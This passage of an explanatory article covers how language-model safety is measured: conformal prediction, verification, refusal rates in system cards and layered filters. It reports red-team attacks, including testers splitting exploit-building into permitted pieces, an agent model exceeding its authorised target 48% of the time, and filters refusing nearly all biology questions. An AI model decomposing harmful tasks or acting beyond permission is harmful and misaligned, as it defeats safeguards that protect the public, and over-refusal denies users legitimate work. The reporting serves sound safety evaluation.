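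Simulations are likely to miss rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, and they cite the extreme-value method and importance sampling as related work. But they did not try either method, and no published study appears to have compared forecasts from the two methods with failures in a real deployment.

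## Can any method guarantee the result for one case?

The forecasts in the previous section are estimates, and nothing limits how wrong one of them can be. Some methods offer a guarantee instead. The best-known statistical one, conformal prediction, replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the correct one. It works with any model, but the guarantee holds only on average. Without further assumptions, no useful method can extend it to every individual input.

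### How conformal prediction works

Suppose an evaluator wants 90% of future answer sets to contain the correct answer. The common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. **Hold out examples.** Set aside 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. **Score the correct answers.** Choose a score that is higher for answers the model finds less likely, such as one minus the probability it gives them. Calculate the score of the correct answer to each question.
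3. **Set a threshold.** Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n examples and an allowed error rate α, take the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. **Build the set.** For a new question, include every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

The set misses the correct answer only if that answer scores above the threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its correct answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally likely. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets then become large.

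*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) applies the method to open-ended questions. The model answers each question several times, and a threshold determines which of these answers go into the set. The set contains at least one acceptable answer with the chosen probability. That probability has an upper limit, because if none of the sampled answers is acceptable, no threshold can produce a set that contains one.

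### Coverage on average and for each input

If ten users ask the same number of questions, and the answer sets always contain the correct answer for nine of them but never for the tenth, coverage is 90%, as the method guarantees.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a method with a 5% overall error rate that is wrong 10% of the time for men and never for women. A guarantee for one case requires conditional coverage, which means that each individual input has, say, a 90% chance of getting a prediction set that contains the correct answer.

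Vovk proved that no method can usefully guarantee the result for one case without assumptions about the data. Lei and Wasserman proved a similar result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). When the answer is a number, the guaranteed range must be infinitely wide on average. When the answer is a category, a 90% guarantee requires the set of predicted categories to include each category at least 90% of the time, whether or not it is correct. If the only categories are "harmful" and "harmless", the set must contain both at least 80% of the time, and a set containing both does not narrow down the answer.

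The data cannot rule out an exception at the new input. Suppose a model has refused 10,000 held-out requests, and a user then sends a new one. The model might refuse it too, or it might always answer this one request and otherwise behave the same. The 10,000 results would be identical in both cases, so the method must produce the same set of predicted outcomes. For the guarantee to hold in either case, that set must include both refusing and answering.

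The theorem strictly applies only to inputs that never recur exactly, such as precise physical measurements. Texts can recur, but most long requests appear only once in any sample, so nearly the same argument applies to them. Vovk points out that when an input recurs often, a method can use only the examples of that input and ignore the rest. Evaluators of language models can produce such examples by sending the same text thousands of times. The bounds from failure-free runs of one request avoid the impossibility result because they use data from that exact input.

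Another option is to assume that similar inputs give similar results. This is risky for language models, because rewording a request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

A weaker goal is to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Demanding 99.5% coverage overall achieves this, because even if all the errors fall in one such group, its error rate is at most 0.5% / 10%, or 5%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution.

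### Guarantees for groups named in advance

More useful guarantees are possible if the evaluator defines the groups beforehand. Vovk's method splits the held-out examples into these groups and sets a separate threshold for each one, so the coverage guarantee holds within every group.

Each group needs its own held-out examples. If a group has too few, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and the set has to include every possible answer. The table shows the smallest total number of held-out examples that avoids this.

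| Guaranteed coverage | One group | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| 99% | 99 | 990 | 9,900 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 9,990 | 99,900 |

These minimums are enough only on average over all the examples the evaluator might have drawn. An unlucky draw can put the threshold too low. One of Vovk's formulas gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most the target plus the square root of 3/(2n). With 1,000 examples, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. If the evaluator splits them equally into ten groups, the margin for each group is 12.2 points. Vovk calls the formula somewhat crude and gives a tighter one, but more data still helps only slowly. According to *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), the best achievable error shrinks with the square root of the average number of examples per group, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

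*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that gives exact coverage for any finite collection of groups, even if they overlap. Rare groups remain a problem for methods that use one pool of data. A basic bound in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers all groups at once, but its margin of error is ten times larger for a group with 1% of the data than for one with 10%. Hazardous requests are a tiny part of ordinary traffic, so an evaluator who wants a guarantee for them should collect them separately.

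The evaluator also cannot avoid the impossibility result by defining a huge number of groups. Barber and colleagues show that when the collection of groups is varied enough relative to the number of examples, the crude solution is again about the best available.

A guarantee for a group still covers only the average within that group, so a 1% limit on failures for requests about nerve agents would not rule out a particular request on which the model fails every time.

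### What the bounds for language models cover

Researchers have recently applied these methods to many uses of language models, and the bounds cover very different things. *ConformalGuard* (2026) sets a phishing filter's threshold using only messages that people have confirmed as legitimate. It guarantees a limit on how many legitimate messages the filter flags by mistake, but not on how many phishing messages get through.

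Other methods try to limit false statements by splitting an answer into separate claims and removing the doubtful ones. The remaining text may read badly, so some methods have a language model repair it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the repair can introduce new false claims.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for bounding the average toxicity of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. The model writes several candidate answers, and an automatic scorer removes those that score above a cut-off. If none is left, the model declines to respond. The method uses human ratings to choose the cut-off, so the guarantee does not depend on the scorer agreeing with people. The guarantee assumes that prompts are independent draws from one population, and the proof holds only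 as the number of rated prompts becomes large.

Bounding the average for the worst tenth is stricter than bounding the overall average, but a single bad prompt can still go unnoticed. If one prompt in 1,000 always gets the most toxic answer possible, it adds only one percentage point to the average for the worst tenth.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a second model, called a guardrail, to check an answer as the first model writes it. When the guardrail flags a claim, the system goes back and rewrites that part. The theorem is worded as a bound on the risk of a single prompt, but the proof bounds only the average risk over prompts like those in the calibration data.

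In tests with two Llama models, the measured risk stayed below the chosen limit of 10%. However, the measure of risk is the guardrail's own score, so the bound does not cover harmful answers that the guardrail scores as safe. A 10% limit would also be far too high for dangerous requests.

Averaging can hide failures even within a single action. AI agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands with separate fields. A command to send an email, for example, has one field for the recipient and another for the text. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that a guarantee for whole calls can hide failures in a rare, high-risk field. An outsider's document may reasonably influence the text of an email, but it should never set the recipient. Their method therefore gives each type of field its own threshold and error limit. This is a group guarantee, and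 it holds while new calls resemble the calibration data or after the developer recalibrates.

Sometimes a target is out of reach unless the model declines many inputs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share it must decline. If its error rate is μ and the target is α, the share is

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

If a model gets 24 of 100 inputs wrong and the target error rate among its answers is 10%, the formula says it must decline at least 15.6% of inputs. Even if it could identify its errors perfectly, it would have to decline 16 of them, leaving eight errors in 84 answers.

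Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. The guarantee's assumption no longer held, so these misses did not contradict the guarantee. The assumption also fails when people choose requests for their effect on the model.

### Rules that block a fixed list

Some guarantees come from code outside the model rather than from sampling. A developer who has found that model B always answers request 37 can add that request to a list of blocked texts. A simple program then compares each incoming text with the list and refuses exact matches without running the model. As long as the program works and every request passes through it, model B will never answer that exact text again.

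The rule covers only the listed texts, so it doesn't cover a listed text with a comma added. The program can block more requests by ignoring punctuation and capital letters, but whether it blocks a request still depends on the characters and not the meaning.

A rule for outputs can also guarantee a result for one case, but only for what the rule covers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models reveal any of 3,294 email addresses from a public collection. A filter with that list could guarantee that no response contains one of the addresses in its usual form, but it would miss an address spelled out in words.

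### Proofs that cover a whole set of inputs

Formal verification can cover far more inputs than anyone could list. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a given property for every input in a defined set. A typical property is that an image classifier's label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

Many verifiers work with ranges instead of single numbers. If one step in the network calculates 2x − y, with x between 0 and 1 and y between 0.2 and 0.5, the result must lie between −0.5 and 1.8. The verifier carries such ranges through every layer. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, the property holds for the whole set, including any input an attacker might choose from it. If not, the ranges may be too wide, so the verifier divides the set into smaller parts and repeats the calculation.

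*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses a refined version of this approach. The networks it checked in the competition were mostly image classifiers and control systems, and the organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network's output can differ from the proven result very close to a decision boundary.

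### Why a meaning is hard to define as a set

To prove that a model refuses every request with a certain hazardous meaning, a verifier first needs an exact definition of those requests. For images, a limit on pixel changes defines a sensible set, because tiny changes leave the picture looking the same. Text has no equivalent limit, because removing the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a translation can keep the meaning while changing every word.

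Researchers can turn sentences into points in a space of numbers and draw a region around them. But the region may include sentences with other meanings, miss many paraphrases, and contain points that match no sentence. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap. In its experiments, regions built from reworded sentences worked better than purely geometric ones but did not eliminate the gap.

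In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this with three classifiers that detect toxic text. For each classifier, they recorded the points that represented 10,000 toxic texts just before the final step, and drew boxes around those points. They then checked whether the final step would label every point in a box as toxic. In every configuration, at least one box contained points that the classifier would label as harmless.

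These points may not correspond to any real text, because nobody can convert them back into words. The boxes also missed many toxic texts. For the largest classifier, based on Llama 3.1 8B, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing, so a successful proof for that box would have left out most of them. Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell curves to the points, which gave certified coverage of 55% to 90%, but this coverage is again a probability over a population.

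A developer could instead use a classifier to define which requests are hazardous. The proof would then cover only the requests that the classifier recognises as hazardous, and an attacker would look for hazardous requests that it misses.

### What verifiers can prove about language models

For one exact prompt, a verifier can calculate bounds on the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. This is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers, and each answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token answers, so the verifier can examine only some of them.

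Suppose a method has found harmless answers with a total probability of 70% and harmful ones with a total of 5%. The remaining 25% could be harmless or harmful, so the failure probability is between 5% and 30%. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, this range is certain to contain the true probability, provided that the rule for labelling answers is accepted.

The method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) directs its search towards harmful answers and calculates only the lower limit, so it can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. BEAVER calculates both limits by always exploring the most probable unfinished answer first.

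Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt safe if the chance of a violation was at most 10%, and risky otherwise. The table adds up the results for the five models, with 300 prompts per model on each task. Many prompts included instructions designed to cause violations, so a large number of risky prompts is not surprising.

| Task | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided |
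|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 592 | 214 | 694 |
| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 |

Each prompt took about two minutes, and answers on these tasks were limited to 32 tokens. Even so, on the toxicity prompts the verifier left an average of about a fifth to two fifths of the probability unresolved, depending on the model. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, it would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. The number of possible answers grows so quickly with length that this is infeasible for answers of ordinary length.

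For a request that a model almost always refuses, repeated runs currently give a much tighter bound on the failure rate than BEAVER does. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1%, while "safe" in the table allows 10%. BEAVER also needs next-token probabilities, so it suits open models and developers checking their own.

Each proof applies to one prompt, one set of model weights and a temperature of 1. To learn about many wordings, Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random from a collection and counted how many were provably risky. For the email addresses, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the collection were risky for each model. Each proof is exact, but the 42% figure describes the collection as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a particular prompt outside the sample is risky.

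## When can a safety decision rest on an aggregate rate?

Developers release models without a guarantee of how they will respond to each hazardous request. They rely on measured rates, deliberate searches for weaknesses and extra safeguards around the model. Their published test results give some idea of how much the rates matter to the release decision.

### Published refusal figures

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Its main figure is the harmless response rate, the share of prompts for which the answer did not help with the harm. This differs slightly from a refusal rate, because a model can refuse a request and then help with it anyway.

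Anthropic measured the rate through its API, the interface that programmers use, without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation). It also measured the rate on its consumer website, claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
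| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) |

Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of the prompts on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai, so the system prompt cut its failures by a factor of 11. It also reversed the two models' ranking, since Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 on the API and worse on claude.ai. A company that builds a product on the API with its own instructions can't assume that either figure applies to its product.

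Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give an injection dose, then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly, so it counted answers like this as failures, even though many discouraged drug use. Some of the answers in the 5.33% are therefore much less alarming than the word "harmful" suggests.

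The single-turn results don't include the number of prompts or the number of repeats per prompt. If the margins are 95% intervals and the responses are independent, ± 0.73 points corresponds to about 3,600 responses for Fable 5.1, and ± 0.16 points to about 53,000 for Opus 5. But 3,600 responses could come from 3,600 prompts run once each or 360 prompts run ten times each, which would be very different evidence about any one prompt.

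On child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15) on the API, an interval that extends above 100% because the usual symmetric formula is unreliable when failures are this rare. Opus 5 scored 100% on the same test with no margin of error, but a perfect score needs a margin too. By the rule of three, 2,000 independent responses without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.15%.

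Anthropic describes a new test of influence operations, such as creating networks of fake citizens to post online. The test has 16 scenarios, each of which produces ten conversations with a simulated user. One bad conversation therefore changes the score by about 0.6 percentage points, and an evaluator who wants to generalise to other scenarios has a sample of only 16.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also separates ordinary harmful requests from deliberate attacks. It has one set of tests with challenging prompts and others for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

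OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a rate from another kind of safety test, which checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The improvement is plainly real unless the test was tiny. How much a customer can conclude from the 0% depends on the number of trials, which the announcement does not give alongside it. After 50 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 6%, and after 1,000, about 0.3%.

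### What the figures decided

In its single-turn results, Anthropic does not say how low the harmless response rate would have had to be to stop the release. It released Fable 5.1 with a lower rate on the API than the other models in the table. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a rate slightly below that of Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without production safeguards, the model also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

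After the results showed that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt, which largely fixed the problem. Anthropic also found weaknesses in long conversations about child safety, and encouraged companies that use the API to add their own safety instructions.

Anthropic chose the biological safeguards for Opus 5.5 based on a judgement about what the model can do. It treats the model as able to help synthesise known biological weapons but not new ones, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Safeguards also affect who can use the latest release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable can be released to all users because it has strong biology and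 cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

In cybersecurity, much of the evidence for these safeguards comes from attempts by people and programs to defeat them. In one of Anthropic's tests of the Fable 5.1 safeguards, an attacking model can make up to 400 calls to the protected one. It is told when a call is blocked and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. The security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

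Results like Gray Swan's are much closer to evidence about individual requests than a refusal rate is, because the attacker searches for a way past the model's safeguards on every question. Anthropic therefore already uses rates for most harms and searches for some of the most serious ones, though a failed search shows only that one attacker did not succeed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises how Anthropic turns its evidence into decisions. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the second biology threshold and thinks most such decisions are good, but he regards them as impressions formed after looking at the data. He asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The same question applies to refusal rates. A rate of 99.5% is hardly a basis for a decision if nobody has said beforehand what would happen at 99% or 98%.

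### Four conditions

A rate supports a decision by way of a multiplication. Suppose N requests of some kind arrive each day, the model fails on a share r of them, and each failure does an average amount of harm s. Adding up over all the kinds of request gives

expected harm per day = N_1 r_1 s_1 + N_2 r_2 s_2 + …

A published aggregate is an average of the r values, weighted by how many prompts of each kind the test contains. It can stand in for the whole sum under four conditions:

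- Harms add up, so that the expected number of failures is what matters.
- The test requests resemble those in use.
- Nobody searches for requests that fail, or keeps retrying.
- Failures are not concentrated in the gravest cases.

A safety decision can rest on an aggregate rate when the harm is rude or clumsy answers, because a thousand of them are roughly a thousand times as bad as one. But with instructions for a weapon, the first complete answer can cause most of the harm, since the person who gets it can copy it and pass it on. The developer then needs the probability of at least one failure across all requests, which can be close to 100% even when the failure rate is tiny.

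Test prompts seldom resemble the requests a model receives in use. Anthropic's test prompts clearly break its rules, but most users' requests don't, so multiplying 0.47% by all of claude.ai's traffic would greatly exaggerate the number of failures. The mix of topics also affects the rate. If a model fails on 10% of drug requests and 0.1% of weapons requests, it fails on 5.05% of a test with equal numbers of both, but on 9.01% of real requests if 90% are about drugs and the rest about weapons. A developer can correct for this by measuring each area separately and weighting the rates by traffic, or avoid the problem by simulating real conversations, as OpenAI does in its forecasts.

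The condition that nobody searches for failures does not hold for any model that can help with something dangerous. In the child safety tests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single requests on the API, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of the longer conversations, in which a simulated user can steer towards a harmful outcome. The two tests also differ in content and marking, so the user's persistence does not explain the whole gap. On claude.ai, the model behaved appropriately throughout 100% of the longer conversations.

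Searchers can also avoid making a harmful request. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known software exploits. Requests that stated the aim were blocked. In ten sessions, the testers split the job into pieces that Anthropic's rules allow, such as fixes and explanations. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. A limit on failures for each request would not have prevented this, because Fable 5.1 broke no rule on any of them. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 contributed little.

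A single percentage can't show whether failures are concentrated in the gravest cases. If Anthropic's 16 policy areas had equal numbers of prompts, a 0.47% failure rate could mean 0.47% in every area, or 7.5% in one area and none in the other 15. The API failures were concentrated in drug requests, which is reassuring on this point. However, in longer API conversations, the same model did worse than its predecessor on biological weapons, violent extremism and surveillance. Anthropic found that its system prompt and production safeguards helped make up for this.

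### Two decisions at the same rate

If a chatbot gets a million requests a day and gives a mildly offensive answer to 0.1% of them, it produces 1,000 minor failures a day. An evaluator who draws 100,000 real requests at random and finds 100 failures can estimate the daily total at roughly 800 to 1,200, which is precise enough for almost any decision the developer has to make.

One such choice might be whether to adopt a stricter setting that halves the failures but wrongly refuses another 0.3% of requests. Each day, users would get 500 fewer offensive answers and 3,000 more needless refusals. The developer can weigh the two without knowing which requests are affected. But it would matter if most of the offensive answers went to speakers of one language, which the developer could check by measuring the rate for each language separately.

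Suppose the same system gets 200 requests a day for help with something gravely dangerous, such as making a nerve agent, and answers 0.1% of them harmfully. It would fail once every five days on average, or 73 times a year.

A 0.1% failure rate on 73,000 of these requests a year would produce 73 sets of usable instructions, which nobody would accept. The true number could be far higher. If the failures come from a few particular wordings and somebody publishes one that always works, the failure rate could rise to nearly 100% without any change in the model. This is less likely with offensive text, because hardly anyone has a reason to spread the wording.

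### A second safeguard

Developers respond by adding a separate filter that checks requests or answers. Suppose the filter misses 1% of hazardous requests. The number of harmful answers that get through depends on the share it misses among the hazardous requests that the model answers, and that share may not be 1%.

| Filter's miss rate on requests the model answers | Harmful answers a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
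|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 1% (independent failures) | 0.73 | 52% |
| 10% | 7.3 | 99.9% |
| 100% (same requests) | 73 | nearly 100% |

Even if the two safeguards fail independently, the chance of at least one harmful answer within a year is about 50%. A developer who trains the filter on the model's known failures might make the safeguards fail together less often than they would independently, as in the top row.

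The evidence about the filter has to come from hazardous requests that the model answered. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses no more than 1% of these, an evaluator has to test it on about 300 of them and find no misses. If the model answers one hazardous request in 1,000, finding 300 takes about 300,000 runs. At 200 hazardous requests a day, collecting that many from real use would take about four years.

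For the chance of any harmful answer in a year to fall to 1%, the combined failure rate would have to be about one in 7.3 million. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 22 million trials without a failure, on requests that resemble the real ones.

A version of the model without safety training answers nearly everything, so it can supply plenty of answers for testing the filter. But most of those answers are to requests that the released model would have refused, and the filter may do better or worse on answers to the other requests.

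SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it is worth testing a model's safeguards both separately and together. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several versions of the model on one of its benchmarks, which contains requests for help with evading screening. With OpenAI's filters switched off, an early version rarely refused these requests, unlike earlier models tested the same way. Versions with all the production safeguards refused every time.

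That is good evidence that the filters blocked the requests in this benchmark that the model failed to refuse. But a test of the complete system would have given a perfect score while one of the two safeguards was almost entirely missing. Anyone who found a way past the filters would have met little further resistance. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark even without the filters. The model came out on November 17.

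Filters also block legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 pass queries to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of these queries are harmless. The figure is much higher for users in the affected fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that one evaluator saw nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions, and that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in a long-task benchmark. The average over sessions hides how much the filters affect a biologist, just as an average refusal rate can hide the danger of one request.

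### Is it reasonable to ask for more than a rate?

Regulators normally judge risk by rates over a population. Aviation authorities, for example, limit failures per hour of flight rather than demanding proof that a particular flight will be safe, and the public accepts that some aircraft will crash. No safeguard is perfect, so a regulator who insisted on certainty for every hazardous request would have to ban language models, and also chemistry textbooks and search engines. The methods that do offer guarantees mostly cover either averages or a single exact text.

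Defenders of rates can also multiply the rate of harmful answers by the chance that one leads to grave harm. Suppose the complete system gives 0.73 harmful answers a year, and one in 10,000 of those leads to an attack that would not have happened otherwise. The added risk is about one attack in 14,000 years. If that is still too high, the developer can lower the rate of harmful answers further.

The opposing view is that grave hazards need evidence about each request. An aircraft's failure rate stays much the same from year to year because nobody steers passenger planes towards conditions the designers forgot to test. But people who want a weapon do look for a request the developer forgot to test, and they can share it. The 0.73 rests on the assumption that they don't. The result also depends on the one in 10,000, which is a guess that no test of a model can check.

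The failure probability of a single request is also a rate, taken over repeated runs, so a regulator can keep using rates but change what they cover. It can use the highest failure rate on a short list of the gravest requests instead of the average over a long mixed list. Princeton University's comment to NIST points out that aircraft systems must already meet specific reliability targets for each category of consequence before they enter service, and suggests something similar for AI.

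The cost of such evidence is high but not absurd. Take 200 of the gravest requests, and suppose the evaluator wants 95% confidence that none of them has a failure probability above 0.1%. The bound must hold for all 200 at once, so each one gets a stricter cut-off, 0.05/200. The number of failure-free runs per request is then

n = ln(200/0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 8,300,

or about 1.7 million runs in all. With 25 wordings of each request there are 5,000 texts, each needing about 11,500 runs, for a total of 58 million. That is a serious expense, though a large developer could afford it for the few hazards that justify it, and importance sampling might reduce it considerably.

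Even a bound of 0.1% on every listed wording leaves a 63% chance of success for someone who can try 1,000 times. The developer would also have to limit retries and search for wordings that are not on the list.

For ordinary harms, a good estimate of the failure rate in each area, measured on requests like the real ones, is the right evidence, and more testing isn't worth the money. This is true of mildly offensive text and probably of most of Anthropic's 16 policy areas. More testing is justified when one success can do great damage and some people will look for it. In those cases, an aggregate rate can justify holding a model back, because a high rate is a problem however the failures are spread, but it can't justify a release on its own.

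### Proposals for better evidence

Developers already have much of the missing information. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that every benchmark run records each item, response and score, and that evaluators routinely discard these records once they have the average. Jiang and colleagues want publishing such records to become the norm wherever it is legal and ethical.

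To show that this is practical, they built OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record keeps the original item separate from the exact text the model received, and includes the model's settings and one or more scores. Readers can therefore check whether two laboratories gave the same test, which they can't do from the usual table of percentages. Researchers also need records like these to find wrong answer keys with item response theory.

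The archive is less useful for measuring how consistently one model responds to the same item. It averages about 67 responses per item, and each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, so most models have probably answered each item only once or a few times.

If test items are published, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score then means little. Jiang and colleagues consider this risk manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on badly validated tests. For hazardous requests, a published list of prompts with high failure rates also shows people how to misuse the model.

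Developers could avoid most of that danger by publishing the counts without the text. For each request, a table could list a code number, the type of hazard, a severity rating, the number of runs and wordings, the number of harmful answers and the judge that labelled them. Anyone could then work out which request has the highest rate of harmful answers, how much of the variation is within requests and how much is between them, and whether the most severe requests draw harmful answers more often than the rest. Vetted outsiders could check the text. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access, so such checks need not delay a release by much.

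The Princeton researchers propose a fuller set of measurements. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and calculated 12 metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and technical faults.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
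- Safety is how often it breaks set rules and how much harm the violations do.

Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, improved only slightly. A buyer therefore can't infer from a higher accuracy score that a new model is more dependable.

Unlike success rates, the safety metrics take severity into account. A language model reads the full record of each task, quotes any violation it finds and rates how serious it is. On a customer service benchmark, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity along with the average, because a system with rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one with frequent harmless ones.

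The researchers also warn that faulty marking distorts these metrics more than it distorts accuracy. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When they removed tasks with known marking errors, predictability scores rose for almost all the agents.

These metrics suit a company that is choosing an agent for refunds or bookings. They suit grave hazards less well, because five runs per task have only a 5% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 100 runs. Most of the metrics are also averages over tasks, so one dangerous exception hardly affects them. Testers can widen the range of tasks, but for a short list of very dangerous requests they need to increase the number of runs from five to thousands.

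Official guidance is moving in the same direction. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to the Princeton comment, the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results alongside the aggregate, and describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.
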